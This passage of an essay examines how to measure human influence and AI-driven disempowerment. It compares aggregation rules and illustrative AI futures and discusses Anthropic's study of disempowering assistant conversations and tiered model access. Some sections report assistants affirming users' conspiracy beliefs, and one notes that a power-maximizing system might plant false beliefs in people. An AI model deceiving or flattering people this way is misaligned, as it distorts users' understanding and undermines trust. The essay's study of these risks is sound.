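The scores also have to measure influence itself, not the resources behind it. Foster and colleagues describe a three-person market where the richest person gives goods to the other two. The person who receives most of the gift spends it on the good that poorer people rely on, which raises its price. The person who receives only a little ends up worse off than before, despite having a larger share of income. Cumulative sums of income would show an improvement, although welfare falls under every rule in the class. Similarly, money given to some campaigners could raise the price of lawyers or advertising for others.

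### Small gains and grave losses

When running sums cross, most rules decide by letting gains to some people make up for losses to others. Several philosophers object to part of this practice. They think many small gains can never outweigh one person's grave loss, but that the number of people on each side can matter when their claims are comparable. This position is called limited aggregation. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, traces one influential form to Frances Kamm, under whose Principle of Irrelevant Utilities some gains are too small to count in a decision when much more is at stake for someone else.

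In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2014) develops a detailed version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. One then adds up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and chooses the side with the larger total.

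One worry is where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests imagining oneself in the place of the person with the weaker claim, with as much concern for one's own interests as morality allows. The claim is relevant if that person could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim in a one-to-one contest. For example, a person may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but may not do so to prevent a headache.

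Suppose a court has wrongly placed a woman under a guardian, who decides where she lives, whom she sees and what she spends. A government can afford either to restore her control over her life or to let a million drivers choose the colour of their number plates. Her options would rise from one to 1,000, and each driver's from 1,000 to 1,001. At ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's P would be very slightly higher with the number plates, despite the protection it gives to a person's last choice. On Voorhoeve's view, no number of drivers would be enough, because nobody could decently put a number plate ahead of the woman's freedom. If the alternative were to give 10,000 tenants the right to contest an eviction, their claims would probably be relevant, and their numbers would count.

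This also differs from maximin, which would accept enormous losses for eight billion people to give the weakest person a tiny gain. On Voorhoeve's view, each of the eight billion has a far stronger claim than that person, because each has much more to lose.

Some evidence suggests that many people think this way. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life but that preventing headaches never could. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases, and 4 per cent thought that enough cases of either could take priority. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the question. Better evidence comes from Oregon, where officials in 1990 ranked capping teeth above treating appendicitis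 on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged.

Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments without much protest. The objection applies to influence too, since governments spend money on small conveniences while people remain wrongly detained. Voorhoeve replies in part that a minor ailment occasionally becomes serious, as when a cold turns into a lung infection. Similarly, a confusing form is a nuisance to most people, but a few will miss a deadline and lose their homes, and their claims may well be relevant.

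### Rankings that go round in circles

The most serious objection is that limited aggregation gives inconsistent rankings. Suppose a government can free one person from solitary confinement, give 1,000 tenants the right to contest an eviction, or let ten million employees choose their working hours. Assume that the tenants' claims are serious enough to weigh against the prisoner's, and that the employees' claims are serious enough to weigh against the tenants' but not against the prisoner's. Then the tenants take priority over the prisoner, the employees over the tenants, and the prisoner over the employees.

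Under Voorhoeve's principle, the government should help the tenants when all three options are possible. But if freeing the prisoner becomes impossible, the government should help the employees instead. Critics find it strange that losing an option the government was never going to take changes what it should do.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality already works like this. If you have a spare room, you may keep it empty, although taking in an asylum seeker would be admirable. But if a friend to whom you once promised the room asks to stay, you may no longer keep it empty just for your own comfort, though you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The friend's request rules out an option even if you don't grant it.

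That is a good reply for someone deciding whom to help, but it doesn't work for a measure. Tomlin points out that whom one ought to help is a separate question from which outcome is better, and that cycles are much harder to accept in answers to the second. A measure that gives each society a single number can't produce cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. So limited aggregation could guide choices between policies, but no formula like P could represent it.

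Other difficulties arise when a policy affects people in different ways. In Tomlin's example, we can save either one person from death or ten from severe impairment, and we should save the ten. Equal numbers of people facing mild impairment are then added to both sides. Mild impairment is serious enough to count against severe impairment but not against death. If each claim must be serious enough to count against the strongest claim on the other side, only the people added to the dying person's side count. Adding enough people to both sides would therefore reverse the decision, although the additions were equal.

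Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, responds to a related argument by Joe Horton. In Hart's version, saving five limbs outweighs saving one life, and saving 1,000 fingers outweighs preventing 100 cases of paraplegia. These verdicts suggest that the limbs and fingers together outweigh the life and the paraplegia cases together. Pairing the same claims differently suggests the opposite, because the life outweighs the fingers, which are irrelevant to it, and the 100 cases of paraplegia easily outweigh the five limbs. Whatever limited aggregation implies about the combined choice, it will conflict with one of the two pairings.

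Hart accepts this and compares it to football, where a team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team whose players work well together. He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claims on the other side. This sets the limbs against the paraplegia cases, which outweigh them. Nothing is left to outweigh the life, and the fingers can't be counted. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) defends limited aggregation against another of Horton's arguments by questioning the principles about sequences of choices that the argument relies on.

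Hart's answer is coherent but awkward for politics. A parliament may be right to accept two reforms when it votes on them separately and right to reject them when it votes on them as a package. Whoever decides what goes into the package then has a good deal of power over the result. P avoids this for groups of people whose gains and losses don't interact, because it adds up everyone's deficits.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* argues against the compromise from the other side. The paper asks how much it matters in itself if a googol (10^100) people each wait a few extra minutes for a show to begin. If it matters enormously, people's intuitions about large numbers are poor, and there is little reason to trust those that support limited aggregation. If it matters very little, the likely explanation is that what happens to separate people never adds up morally. The paper favours the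 second answer and compares moral significance to sprinting ability. Usain Bolt is faster than either of two ordinary runners, and their abilities don't add up to a combined ability that could exceed his.

People can pool influence, as voters do, so it isn't quite like sprinting. But the argument is about how much each person's influence matters, and on that question it is a real challenge to every rule that adds up scores. Its weakness is that a thousand deaths do seem much worse than one, as the paper admits.

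### Reporting several figures

Someone unconvinced by any single rule could publish a few separate figures instead, such as the median person's influence, the influence of the bottom tenth and the share held by the top tenth. With only five people, fifths have to do:

| Society | Median | Lowest fifth | Top fifth's share of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 options | 4 options | 20% |
| Concentrated | 2 options | 2 options | 89% |
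| One Left Behind | 8 options | 1 option | 24% |

Equal does better than Concentrated on all three figures. One Left Behind has the highest median but the lowest bottom figure, so the table doesn't settle where it ranks, and neither do the running sums in bits. Converting everything to bits wouldn't change the order in any column. The table also shows that Concentrated has a very powerful member and that One Left Behind has somebody with no choice, which a single score would hide.

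Governments are having a similar argument about national progress. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report for the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators to set beside national income. It also recommends developing a small number of headline figures, because a long list does not always work best for public communication or high-level decisions. According to Bizikova and Adhikari, the group could not agree on a single headline indicator. The United Nations (2026) reports that contributors to the talks that followed still disagree about whether to have no headline number, a few, or one composite index.

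The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks this is a false choice. His *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) argues that officials who use a set of figures to make consistent decisions are ranking combinations of those figures, whether or not they realise it, and that a single number could represent the ranking. Suppose a government adopts a reform that takes its society from Equal to One Left Behind. It has judged that raising the median from four options to eight is worth cutting the bottom from four to one. If it later rejects a reform that has the same effect on the median and the top share but cuts the bottom only to two, it has contradicted itself unless it has some other reason.

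That seems right about any particular choice, but it doesn't follow that the government must have a complete index. One decision shows only that the weights fall within some range. Officials could act when all the plausible rules agree and leave the remaining cases to a vote. Fleurbaey's argument also assumes that decisions ought to meet a consistency requirement that supporters of limited aggregation reject.

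Fleurbaey's case against starting from the list of figures is harder to answer. People who start there and later want a total tend to use equal weights, as the Human Development Index does, because they have no reason to choose others. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, stress that the weights help determine how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another, so whoever sets them is making a value judgement and should do it openly. Fleurbaey would start from a theory of what matters and derive the figures from it. He would still need to report the components, because a total is of little use without them. If it falls, "everybody wants to know why".

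The mean version of P can be split into average influence and a penalty for inequality. At ξ = 1, One Left Behind scores 0.26 bits less than Equal, because its average influence is 0.40 bits higher but its inequality penalty is 0.66 bits. Concentrated scores 0.69 bits less than Equal, entirely because of inequality.

Since people won't agree on how much priority the worse off deserve, Fleurbaey recommends several indices, each with its own set of supporting figures. For influence, a statistical office could publish the mean version at a few values of ξ. Readers could then see which comparisons hold at every published value and which depend on the choice of ξ.

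Heitzig and Potham do need a single number, because a machine that chooses actions by formula can't use judgement to weigh three separate figures. They expect the number to miss some subtle aspects of power, and they worry that a system maximizing it could seriously damage whatever it leaves out. They therefore have the system choose higher-scoring actions more often, without always choosing the highest. This limits the damage but doesn't reveal it, so the people overseeing such a system would still want to track the median, the bottom tenth and the top share separately.

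## How the choice of rule changes the verdict on AI futures

People who agree about what AI will do to each person's influence can still disagree about whether it will disempower their society. The table shows a society of 1,000 people today and in four possible futures. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured influence in bits for a real population, and the futures are not forecasts.

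| Society | Scores in bits | Total in options | Total in bits | P at ξ = 1 | Lowest score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 people at 12, 990 at 6 | 104,320 | 6,060 | −3.95 | 6 |
| Narrow Control | 10 people at 30, 990 at 3 | 10.7 billion | 3,270 | −6.95 | 3 |
| Most Gain | 900 people at 9, 100 at 2 | 461,200 | 8,300 | −4.74 | 2 |
| Broad Gain | 10 people at 14, 990 at 8 | 417,280 | 8,060 | −1.95 | 8 |
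| General Loss | 1,000 people at 3 | 8,000 | 3,000 | −6.97 | 3 |

Most people today have six bits, or 64 options. In Narrow Control, ten people use AI to become vastly more powerful and everyone else drops to eight options. In Most Gain, 890 ordinary people rise to 512 options, the ten most powerful fall to 512, and the other 100 people drop to four. In Broad Gain, everyone gains two bits. In General Loss, everyone drops to eight options, which could happen if institutions stopped depending on people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

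Broad Gain ranks above Today and General Loss ranks below it in every column, because everyone has more influence in Broad Gain and less in General Loss. Only a rule that counted someone's gain as bad could reverse either ranking, but a count of people below a minimum can fail to show the improvement. If the minimum is four bits, nobody is below it in either Today or Broad Gain.

The rules disagree about the other futures:

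- The total in options ranks Narrow Control first, then Most Gain, then Today.
- The total in bits ranks Most Gain first, then Today, then Narrow Control.
- P ranks Today first, then Most Gain, then Narrow Control.
- Maximin ranks Today first, then Narrow Control, then Most Gain.

### A few people gain and the rest lose

Narrow Control does so well in options because each of the ten has more than a billion of them. Applying the limit of a million per person used in earlier examples would not change the ranking, since the total would still be about ten million. The other 990 people lose 55,440 options between them, and the ten could offset this with very little extra influence, going from 12 bits each to about 13.2.

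Measured in bits, they would each need 309, far more than anyone could plausibly have. Today's running sums in bits are higher than Narrow Control's at every point, so the disagreement about this future is mostly about which scale to use.

Much of the debate about AI concerns the difference between Narrow Control and General Loss. Bales lists a group of humans using AI to seize power as one possible form of disempowerment, alongside cases where AI systems end up in charge. Measured in options, Narrow Control has over a million times as much influence as General Loss, but its P is only about 0.01 bits higher, and maximin ranks the two equally. Under a rule that gives strong priority to the weak, it makes little difference whether ten people or no one holds the influence that everyone else has lost, unless the ten affect the other 990 people's scores.

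### Most people gain and some lose

Most Gain is harder to judge, and the disagreement over it is about values as well as scale. The next table uses the mean version of P, which gives the equally distributed equivalent in bits, at three levels of inequality aversion.

| ξ | Today | Most Gain | Narrow Control | General Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.03 | 6.96 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 6.01 | 5.22 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
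| 4 | 6.00 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Most Gain ranks above Today at ξ = 0.5, ties with it at about ξ = 0.75, and ranks below it at ξ = 1. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow any ξ above zero, so they don't settle whether this future is better or worse than the present.

At ξ = 1, the deficits of the 100 people left behind add up to 25, whereas the deficits of everyone in Today add up to about 15.5, so Most Gain would rank below Today even if AI made the other 900 people all-powerful. Raising the 100 from 2 bits each to about 2.9 would bring Most Gain level with Today. They would then have about seven options each instead of four, but would still have lost almost nine-tenths of the options they have today. Most Gain would also rank above Today if 54 people, instead of 100, were left at 2 bits.

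Maximin ranks Most Gain below Today unless everyone has more than six bits. It also ranks Most Gain below General Loss, so by this rule it would be better for all 1,000 people to fall to eight options than for 900 to rise to 512 and 100 to fall to four. P puts these two futures in the same order once ξ is above about 3.3. That ranking seems very hard to defend, which is a reason to be wary of high values of ξ even if one shares the worry about disempowerment.

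A threshold rule can judge the same future as better or worse than today, depending on where the minimum is set. If the minimum is four bits, nobody falls below it today, but 100 people do in Most Gain. If it is seven bits, 990 people fall below it today, and Most Gain looks like a large improvement.

The comparison between Most Gain and Broad Gain may be closer to the choices that governments and companies face. Both totals rank Most Gain slightly higher. A government that wanted to maximise total influence would therefore reject a policy that gave everyone two more bits and choose one that gave most people three more but left a tenth of the population with four options each. P and maximin both favour Broad Gain by a wide margin.

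### Whether most people have much influence to lose

Some writers on AI think gradual disempowerment would make little difference to most people, because most people already have hardly any influence over civilisation. An employer can replace a typical worker with someone similar. One shopper doesn't move prices, one vote almost never decides an election, and very few people have any say in which technologies companies develop. Even powerful people tend to have power in only one area, so a head of government can't steer popular culture. If bankers, officials and engineers already make the big decisions without consulting the typical person, that person may not care when AI systems start making them instead.

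This argument depends on measuring a narrow kind of influence and judging the result by the typical person. Suppose we count only influence over the direction of civilisation, and that ten people have 12 bits each while the other 990 have none. If the ten then lose all their influence, the median and the lowest score stay at zero, and P at ξ = 1 falls by only about 0.01 bits, but the total in options falls by about 98 per cent. So the conclusion that little would change is correct under some rules and badly wrong under others. P is one of the rules that show little change, which is a little surprising because its designers chose it out of worry about disempowerment.

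However, the 990 score nothing partly because individual scores, as with voting, leave out what people can do together. Employees can strike, and taxpayers can make governing difficult, because employers and governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this need will disappear. If it did, individual scores might barely change while people lost most of what they can do as a group.

The narrow score also leaves out influence over one's own life, which is probably most of the influence that most people have. Someone who can't affect interest rates can usually still choose whom to live with and what work to apply for. Whether people keep those choices depends partly on institutions they can't influence individually. People who make the argument often add that the typical person is reasonably happy anyway, and that an AI-run economy could make everybody much richer. Both points may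 be true, but they are about welfare rather than empowerment.

### Counting conversations instead of people

*Who's in Charge?* provides some of the best evidence so far about disempowerment in everyday use of AI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or take over actions that ought to reflect the user's values. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

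According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Typical severe cases included the assistant confirming a user's belief in an elaborate plot against them, or writing every message in a romance for the user to send word for word.

These rates come from a threshold rule applied to conversations, so they depend on where the threshold is. Counting mild and moderate cases along with severe ones would raise the rate for distorted beliefs from 1 in 1,300 to roughly 1 in 46. The same result also sounds much worse as a number than as a share. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind daily, which is 0.076 per cent of conversations.

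A more serious limitation is that the number of severe conversations doesn't show how many people AI is disempowering. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year. If the severe cases fell on people at random, about 32 per cent of users would have at least one each year. If they instead made up half of each affected user's conversations, only about 1 user in 650 would be affected, but far more seriously. The first pattern is a small harm shared by about a third of users, and the second is closer to Most Gain. A total would be the same for both if each severe conversation did the same harm, but P would be lower for the second.

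There is some evidence that the cases are concentrated. Anthropic found that they mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotional decisions, and that the rates were much higher in conversations about relationships than in those about software. But the researchers couldn't follow individual users across conversations. An aggregate measure would need evidence from the user-level studies, interviews and randomised trials that Anthropic recommends.

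*Who's in Charge?* also says explicitly that its concept of disempowerment concerns outcomes, rather than the capacity to influence them. Someone who lets an assistant write a public comment that misstates their views counts as disempowered, even though they could have written an accurate one. Heitzig and Potham's measure, P, can give the opposite result when people hold false beliefs. They expect that a system trying to raise human power might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if true beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. This could happen if people would cooperate only when they were too optimistic about each other. P would rise, while the method in *Who's in Charge?* would record a distortion of reality.

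### Telling good uses from bad ones

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, makes the more basic complaint that many proposals to track disempowerment can't distinguish an empowering use of AI from a disempowering one. If everybody used AI to write all their code, a measure of automation would show humans doing almost nothing. But the programmers might be getting far more done and still deciding what to build.

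The post suggests several signs that could help separate the cases. People may be losing influence if they can no longer predict what a system will do, say they feel disempowered, or approve an AI system's decisions without really checking them. To test for the last of these, researchers could insert decisions that a careful supervisor should reject and count how many are approved. One reply to the post points out that such tests mostly catch failures that are easy to anticipate. A supervisor might notice a problem and still do nothing, for instance because the organisation fears legal liability.

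Self-report looks like the weakest of these signs. Claude users who gave feedback rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them also rated their conversations favourably, although users who regretted sending a message the assistant had written did not. Asking people whether they feel disempowered would probably miss many of those who are of most concern in the study.

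Sorting uses into good and bad would improve the individual scores, but we would still need a rule for combining them. Suppose nine-tenths of AI uses are empowering and the rest are disempowering. The overall result could be Broad Gain if everyone has the same mixture, but Most Gain if the disempowering uses all belong to the same tenth of the population. In both cases 90 per cent of uses are empowering, so that figure alone can't distinguish them.

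The post also warns that formal measures of empowerment may be poor targets for an AI system. Someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons wouldn't be very empowered. Channel capacity would give that person an enormous score, because each button does something different. Heitzig and Potham's measure would give a low score if the model of the person included their ignorance of what the buttons do.

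### Measuring the gap between groups

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose tracking how AI shifts power among four groups: universities, civil society (which includes the general public), the technology sector and governments. For each pair of groups, they would record what resources one has for influencing the other, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side would give up to exert or resist that influence. They call it "futile" to describe a group's power with a single absolute number because they treat power as a relationship. The index is only a design so far, and they recommend settling the details through repeated rounds of anonymous consultation with experts from all four groups.

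A measure of gaps can rank futures very differently from a measure of levels. In the society of 1,000 people, the gap between the strongest and the weakest is six bits in both Today and Broad Gain, so an index based on that gap would score them the same, even though everyone has four times as many options in Broad Gain. The gap is seven bits in Most Gain, 27 in Narrow Control and zero in General Loss, so the index would rank General Loss as the best future, although it is the worst under most other rules.

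Kim and colleagues could reply that their concern is democracy, not measuring how empowered everyone is. They think a legitimate democracy depends on institutions that stop any one group from dominating the others. An index of gaps suits that purpose, and it would give a much earlier warning of Narrow Control than the total in options would.

The index would be less useful for detecting gradual disempowerment, though. Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among human actors and measure the power of the groups that shape AI, not that of the AI systems. If all four groups lost influence to machines at the same rate, the gaps between them might not change. The index would also put almost the whole population into one group, civil society, so it couldn't distinguish Most Gain from Broad Gain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of their groups is uniform and leave the final choice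 of groups to the consultation.

They do offer an early judgement, based on trends such as growing private investment in AI, that the technology sector is gaining power relative to the other three groups. That seems likely, but it rests mainly on the sector's resources, which are only one of the things they want to measure.

### Who gained capability in 2026

In 2026 the companies with the strongest AI models began giving some organisations more capable versions than the public got. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix those flaws first. The initial partners were 11 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. By June the project had roughly 200 partners in over 15 countries, according to Help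 Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

That month Anthropic also released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models with advanced hacking skills. Mirchandani's *Anthropic’s most powerful AI is making a comeback* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's models became available again in late June after an interruption, a small group of trusted users got Mythos 5 back first.

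The two tiers still existed in November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists the latest restricted model at the same price as its public counterpart, so approval rather than money divides the two groups of customers. Organisations doing approved security or life sciences work can apply for the restricted model, and those doing general office work can't.

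The evidence doesn't establish that this is the first step towards Narrow Control. The public versions have become more capable too, and the number of partners has grown. Restricting the strongest hacking tools may also protect everybody else's influence. Axios reports that a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. If anyone could do that, a few criminals might gain options while a great many people lost control of their computers and savings. The total measured in options could still rise, but P would almost certainly fall. However, whoever decides which organisations get access has a kind of power that counting users or partners wouldn't measure.

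Evidence about ordinary users comes mostly from counts of how many people use AI at all. Microsoft (2026) estimates that the share of working-age people using a generative AI product rose from 22.9 to 24.7 per cent in the Global North between the first and second halves of 2025, and from 13.1 to 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft concludes that adoption grew almost twice as fast in the North. This is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but proportional growth was about 8 per cent in both regions.

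The verdict again depends on whether we count options or bits. The gap widened in options, where equal additions count equally, but hardly changed in bits, where equal multiplications do. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* reports use at 27.5 per cent in the North and 15.4 per cent in the South. These figures are about 11 per cent and 9 per cent higher than the previous ones, so the gap widened on both scales.

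Whether people use AI doesn't show how much influence they have. Microsoft bases its estimates on adjusted data from its own products and counts everyone who used generative AI during the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as a company director with a hundred AI agents. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier edition, estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI.

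### What nobody has measured

To place a real society in the first table, researchers would need to know how much influence people get from using AI, but they lack this information at both ends of the distribution. When an organisation has early access to a model, we know that it can do something new, but not how many more outcomes it can bring about or which of its members can decide on them.

What happens to people who don't use AI may matter even more. If the 100 people left behind in Most Gain kept the six bits they have today instead of falling to two, P at ξ = 1 would be about −1.73, higher than in Broad Gain, and the lowest score would be the same as today. The case against Most Gain therefore depends on these people losing influence, not on their failing to gain any. Adoption figures don't measure this difference. A farmer without internet access might carry on much as before, or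 might lose her buyers to competitors who use AI. The assistant experiments by Yang and colleagues show that one person's AI can reduce a bystander's influence, but they used only a small simulated grid.

The share of influence that AI systems hold is also unknown. No column in the first table includes it, and two societies with identical human scores could differ greatly in how easily people could take decisions back from AI systems.

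The rule determines which of these gaps to fill first. For the total in options, measuring the ten people at the top matters most. In Narrow Control, underestimating their scores by one bit would cut the society's total in half. For P at ξ = 1, whether those ten have 12 bits or 30 changes the result by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, while underestimating the other 990 by one bit would lower P by one bit. A statistical office that used P would need to spend most of its budget on finding and interviewing people with very little influence, including those who never appear in a technology company's usage data.
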